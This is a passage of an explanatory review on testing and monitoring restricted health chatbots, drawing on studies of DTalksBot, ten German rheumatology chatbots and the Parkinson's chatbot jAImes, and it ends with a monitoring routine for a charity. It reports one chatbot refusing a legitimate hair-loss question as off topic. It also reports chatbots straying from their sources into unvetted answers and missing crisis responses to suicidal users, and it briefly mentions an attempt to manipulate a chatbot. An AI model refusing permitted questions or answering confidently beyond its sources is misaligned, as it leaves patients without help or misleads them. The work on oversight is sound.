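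Participants rated DTalksBot 4.06 out of 5 for usability and 4.08 for the credibility of its messages, but 3.69 for trust and 3.08 for empathy. These are first impressions from a short, paid session, and only three of the 24 participants had used a generative chatbot for health information before. The low empathy score is still a concern for operators, because 30 of the questions were about stress and mental health.

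Four family doctors who specialise in diabetes then read the conversations. They approved of how DTalksBot referred people to their own doctor when they asked about changing treatment. But it often recommended plenty of protein without allowing for kidney disease, which can make that advice harmful. One doctor worried that it would present the same average blood sugar as normal for everyone, when an elderly person may need a different target. Another noticed that a question about corn silk water, a folk remedy, led to remarks on smoking and low blood sugar.

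The way DTalksBot stored its sources may have contributed to these faults. The software split each document into single sentences and gave the model the five closest to the question. This can easily separate a sentence recommending protein from the next one, which excludes people with kidney disease. Five loosely related sentences can also produce a rambling answer.

Jeon and colleagues show DTalksBot declining a question about hair loss as off topic, and present this as a safety feature. But some kinds of hair loss are more common in people with diabetes, so a diabetes charity might well want its chatbot to answer it.

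### Ten chatbots for rheumatic diseases

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of restricted chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, rheumatologists at 13 German centres gave patients leaflets with links to ten chatbots, each for a different rheumatic disease. Every chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had one source, the current German guideline for its disease. Users asked 6,291 questions in 1,534 sessions.

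Users rated 2,671 of the answers and liked 92.9 percent of those. When they disliked an answer, it was usually because it lacked detail. Of the 602 people who completed a questionnaire, 80.2 percent considered the chatbot a useful addition to existing patient material, 67.3 percent found its answers trustworthy and 56.0 percent preferred it to searching the internet. As with JEM, these ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and a patient can like an answer without knowing that it is wrong.

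Wilhelmi and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge the answers. It rated 79.1 percent fully correct, 14.9 percent partly correct and 6.0 percent (about 377 answers) incorrect, which the study defines as having major errors that could cause harm. But when the same model rated safety separately, it marked only 11 answers as potentially unsafe. Two rheumatologists reviewed those 11 and agreed that one was unsafe, a statement that patients could have cortisone injected under the skin during a flare.

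These two results are hard to reconcile. Most of the 377 errors may have been less dangerous than the definition implies, or the safety rating may have missed many of them. The study reports no medical review of all 377 that could settle the question. The judge agreed closely with the rheumatologists on the safety of 100 randomly chosen answers, but nearly all answers in a random sample will be safe, so a judge that rated every answer safe would also have agreed closely with them. The researchers had also used the doctors' ratings of those 100 answers to refine the judge's instructions. They acknowledge that the study can't establish whether the judge reliably detects rare dangerous answers.

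The results also show that a restricted chatbot can stray from its sources. The chatbots declined 263 questions, and most of these refusals were justified, since the rheumatologists found that the guidelines could have answered only 45 of the questions. But the judge found that the retrieved passages fully supported only 45.0 percent of all answers and gave no adequate support to 10.9 percent. These percentages are rough, because the judge agreed only weakly with a rheumatologist on this measure. Still, Wilhelmi and colleagues confirm that the chatbots sometimes answered from their training, despite instructions to keep strictly to the guideline and settings that reduced random variation. Some of those answers were medically sound, but no one had vetted them.

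Some errors also came from following guidelines that were behind current practice. One chatbot wrote that no drugs in the JAK inhibitor class were specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. A user left a comment naming two that were. A comment box is a simple way to catch such mistakes if someone reads the comments.

Wilhelmi and colleagues compare their results with those of Draelos and colleagues, who found that 5 to 13 percent of general chatbots' answers were unsafe. They rightly warn that the comparison doesn't show their own chatbots are safer, because the two studies used different questions and raters. Their German chatbots had no way to escalate urgent messages and no live safety monitoring.

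### 129 days of jAImes

The most detailed account of a restricted chatbot in unsupervised public use is of jAImes, a Parkinson's chatbot from the foundation Parkinson Stiftung. Lange and colleagues analysed all 2,035 conversations (6,146 messages) from November 11, 2025 to March 20, 2026. Most conversations were short, and 42.4 percent had only one message.

jAImes divides the work between two language models, which its developers call agents. The advisory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, talks to the user and applies the safety rules. When someone asks a medical question, it sends a query to the database agent, Mistral Small 3.2. That agent writes an answer using only passages from 221 vetted documents, and the advisory agent then puts the answer into plain language. Keeping the sources apart from the conversation makes it easier to check what came from the documents. But two models have to restate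 the material, so either can introduce a mistake, and users typically waited 33 seconds for a reply.

After the 129 days, a third model, Mistral Medium, graded every conversation. It rated 88.6 percent good, 11.0 percent partially adequate and 0.4 percent inadequate. Most of the partially adequate ones lacked some information, such as details of local self-help groups or new drugs. The model also flagged 212 conversations for human review, and users had given negative feedback in 28. Some conversations were in both groups, so Lange read 224 in total and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events.

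The two neurologists then read 100 conversations chosen at random from the 1,803 that the model had rated good. They found four more critical events.

| Critical event | How the team found it | Class of failure |
|---|---|---|
| False details about a clinical trial and its lead researcher | Flag or complaint | Knowledge boundary |
| A content filter cut off an apparent attempt to manipulate the chatbot | Flag or complaint | Robustness |
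| Poor or missing crisis response to suicidal thoughts (three conversations) | Flag or complaint | Escalation |
| Unsuitable drug, memantine, recommended for Parkinson's dementia | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
| Wrong duration given for slow-release levodopa | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
| Amantadine recommended for tremor, though it is not a first choice | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |
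| A levodopa medicine identified as a different drug, selegiline | Random sample | Knowledge boundary |

In two of the three conversations about suicide, jAImes gave emergency contacts but did not follow the rest of its protocol. In the third, a person wrote about suicidal thoughts shortly after being diagnosed with Parkinson's, and jAImes offered no contacts or direct support, although its system prompt listed suicidality as a trigger for the emergency response. The team discovered this failure only when it analysed the records after March 20, and it couldn't contact the person because users are anonymous.

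### Why the two counts don't add up to a rate

The neurologists read only 100 of the 1,803 conversations rated good and found four critical events in them. If that sample was typical, about 4 percent of all the conversations rated good, or 72, contained a critical error. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.6 to 9.8 percent, or about 29 to 177 conversations. Dividing the nine critical events found (these four and five others) by all 2,035 conversations gives about 0.4 percent, which is far too low because the neurologists didn't read the other 1,703 conversations rated good.

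Adding 72 and five wouldn't give a sound total either. The grading model rated and flagged conversations separately, so the flagged conversations are not the same set as those it rated below good. At least eight of the 232 conversations rated below good were never read by a person, because the team reviewed only 224 in all. Lange and colleagues therefore give no overall rate of critical events.

The two methods also found different problems. Flags and complaints led to the conversations about suicide, while the random sample turned up only errors about medicines. This may be because a missing helpline number is obvious from the conversation, but a wrong drug name reads just as fluently as the right one, so a grader that doesn't know the right name can miss the error. The 88.6 percent is therefore weak evidence of medical accuracy. The sample had no mishandled suicidal messages, but they are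 too rare for 100 conversations to show much about them.

Lange and colleagues' comparison of jAImes with the general chatbots audited by Tiller and colleagues is weak evidence about which is safer. The audit used deliberately difficult subjects, while jAImes answered whatever its users asked.

### Three kinds of failure

Lange and colleagues sort the nine events into classes because each class needs a different fix. In a knowledge boundary failure, the search results don't cover the question, and the model answers with a confident guess. The operator can respond by setting a stricter search threshold, stating uncertainty more clearly and adding documents. In a robustness failure, manipulative or ironic wording misleads the chatbot, so the operator needs to revise the system prompt and test it with hostile messages. An escalation failure is a missed or mishandled emergency response. To prevent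 one, the operator needs to test the emergency routine with realistic messages.

The knowledge boundary class may be too broad. Levodopa is the main drug for Parkinson's disease, so 221 documents on the disease almost certainly cover it. When jAImes confused a levodopa medicine with selegiline, the search may have returned the wrong passage, or one of the two models may have misread the right passage. Adding documents would fix neither problem. An operator should look at the passages the model received before choosing a repair. It is also debatable whether the robustness event was a failure, since the filter that cut off the exchange may have worked as intended.

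### Who checked the chatbot

The people who studied jAImes had a stake in it. The founder of the company that built it was one of the two first authors and wrote the grading model's instructions. The foundation's president helped design the study and supervised the clinical side.

To limit these conflicts, the team let only the two neurologists, who have no ties to the company or the foundation, decide which events were critical. This is a real safeguard, and the paper is frank about the failures, but the check was not fully external. Both neurologists work in the same hospital department as the foundation's president. Lange, who designed the monitoring method and also works there, had set aside 179 of the 224 conversations before the neurologists saw the rest. The neurologists also divided the random sample between them, so most of those conversations received only one opinion.

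### What health benchmarks miss

jAImes went public without a formal safety test. Clinicians had tried it informally for about six months, and had even attempted to trick it, but they found none of these failures. The developers could have used a published benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, but that might not have revealed the problem with suicidal messages either.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used mostly GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 questions, or 0.39 percent. That isn't low compared with real use, since the three conversations about suicide that jAImes mishandled were 0.15 percent of its total. But a benchmark doesn't have to match real use, and it should include more of the rare messages that matter most.

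Of the 73 questions, 62 came from a single set of medical forum posts, where people usually explain their situation at length. Only nine were in the newer benchmarks, which consist of conversations and fitness-tracker data. A model could fail all nine and its overall score would hardly change. *DistressBench* has since filled part of this gap, but only for general assistants.

Rajkomar and colleagues found other gaps that affect a diabetes charity. Only 5.5 percent of the questions were about managing a long-term illness, and 1.3 percent concerned diabetes. By contrast, the researchers note, 39 percent of visits to American doctors are mainly for long-term conditions, though the comparison is imperfect because people don't take the same problems to a doctor and a chatbot. Children featured in 6.4 percent of the questions and people over 65 in 4.6 percent. The figure for over-65s may be too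 low, because a 70-year-old who doesn't mention their age counts as an ordinary adult. But 71 percent of the jAImes users who gave their age were between 60 and 79, so the questions underrepresent older users of at least some services.

About 92 percent of the benchmark questions were single messages, while the typical session with the German rheumatology chatbots had three exchanges. All four researchers work for Apple, which has since launched its own health chatbot, but they have published their classification tool so others can check the counts.

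Benchmarks also usually test a language model by itself, so they can't show whether the charity's search finds the right leaflet, or whether its topic filter blocks a message before the distress detector processes it.

### A routine for testing and monitoring

Lange and colleagues call their monitoring method CARE-LLM. It has four parts: automatic grading of every conversation, expert review of the flagged ones, a random check of the rest, and repairs matched to the type of failure. A diabetes charity could adopt it with some additions to cover the weaknesses found in the study.

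1. Before launch, the charity's nurses write a few hundred test messages, based where possible on real calls to its helpline. For each one they list what a good reply must contain. The set should include questions that the leaflets don't answer, messages from older people and parents, and signs of distress both with and without blood sugar readings. The nurses decide in advance what counts as a pass, and test the complete chatbot on its website.

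2. At launch, staff record the versions of the model, system prompt, embedding model and collection, and keep them fixed for a set period. The jAImes team did this for all 129 days, so every failure belonged to one known version. An urgent safety repair should still go ahead at once, with a note of the date.

3. The distress detectors work during the conversation. The grading of jAImes took place only after the study period, which is acceptable for a gap about self-help groups but far too late for a suicidal user.

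4. Each week, a language model from a different developer grades every conversation against a written checklist. It should have the passages that the chatbot used, so that it can compare drug names, doses and time limits with the source.

5. A nurse reads every conversation that the grader flags, along with every complaint. Doubtful cases go to a doctor who has no part in running the chatbot. A second person should occasionally reread some of the conversations that the nurse has dismissed.

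6. The nurse also reads a random sample of conversations that nobody flagged, and a second reader checks some of the same ones to see how often the two disagree.

7. When someone finds a serious error, staff trace its cause, repair it and rerun all the test messages. They then add the failed message to the set in several different wordings.

The random sample in step 6 needs to be larger when the errors are rarer. If a proportion *p* of conversations contain a certain error, the chance of finding at least one of those conversations in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

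| Conversations read | Error in 4% of conversations | Error in 1% | Error in 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87% | 39% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 14% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 78% |

A sample of 100 is therefore very likely to reveal the kind of medicine errors that jAImes made. At three minutes each, reading them would take about five hours, which even a small charity could manage every month or two. The sample would probably miss failures as rare as the mishandled messages about suicide, so the charity has to rely on its test messages and live detectors to catch those.

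Step 7 needs more care than it may seem to. After the study period, the jAImes developers strengthened the crisis protocol and retested the conversation in which it had failed, and this time the emergency response appeared. The retest is reassuring about that conversation, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would respond if another user put the same thought differently. The developers also replaced the database agent and the embedding model during the same maintenance, so nobody knows yet whether the 4 percent error rate applies to the version people use now.
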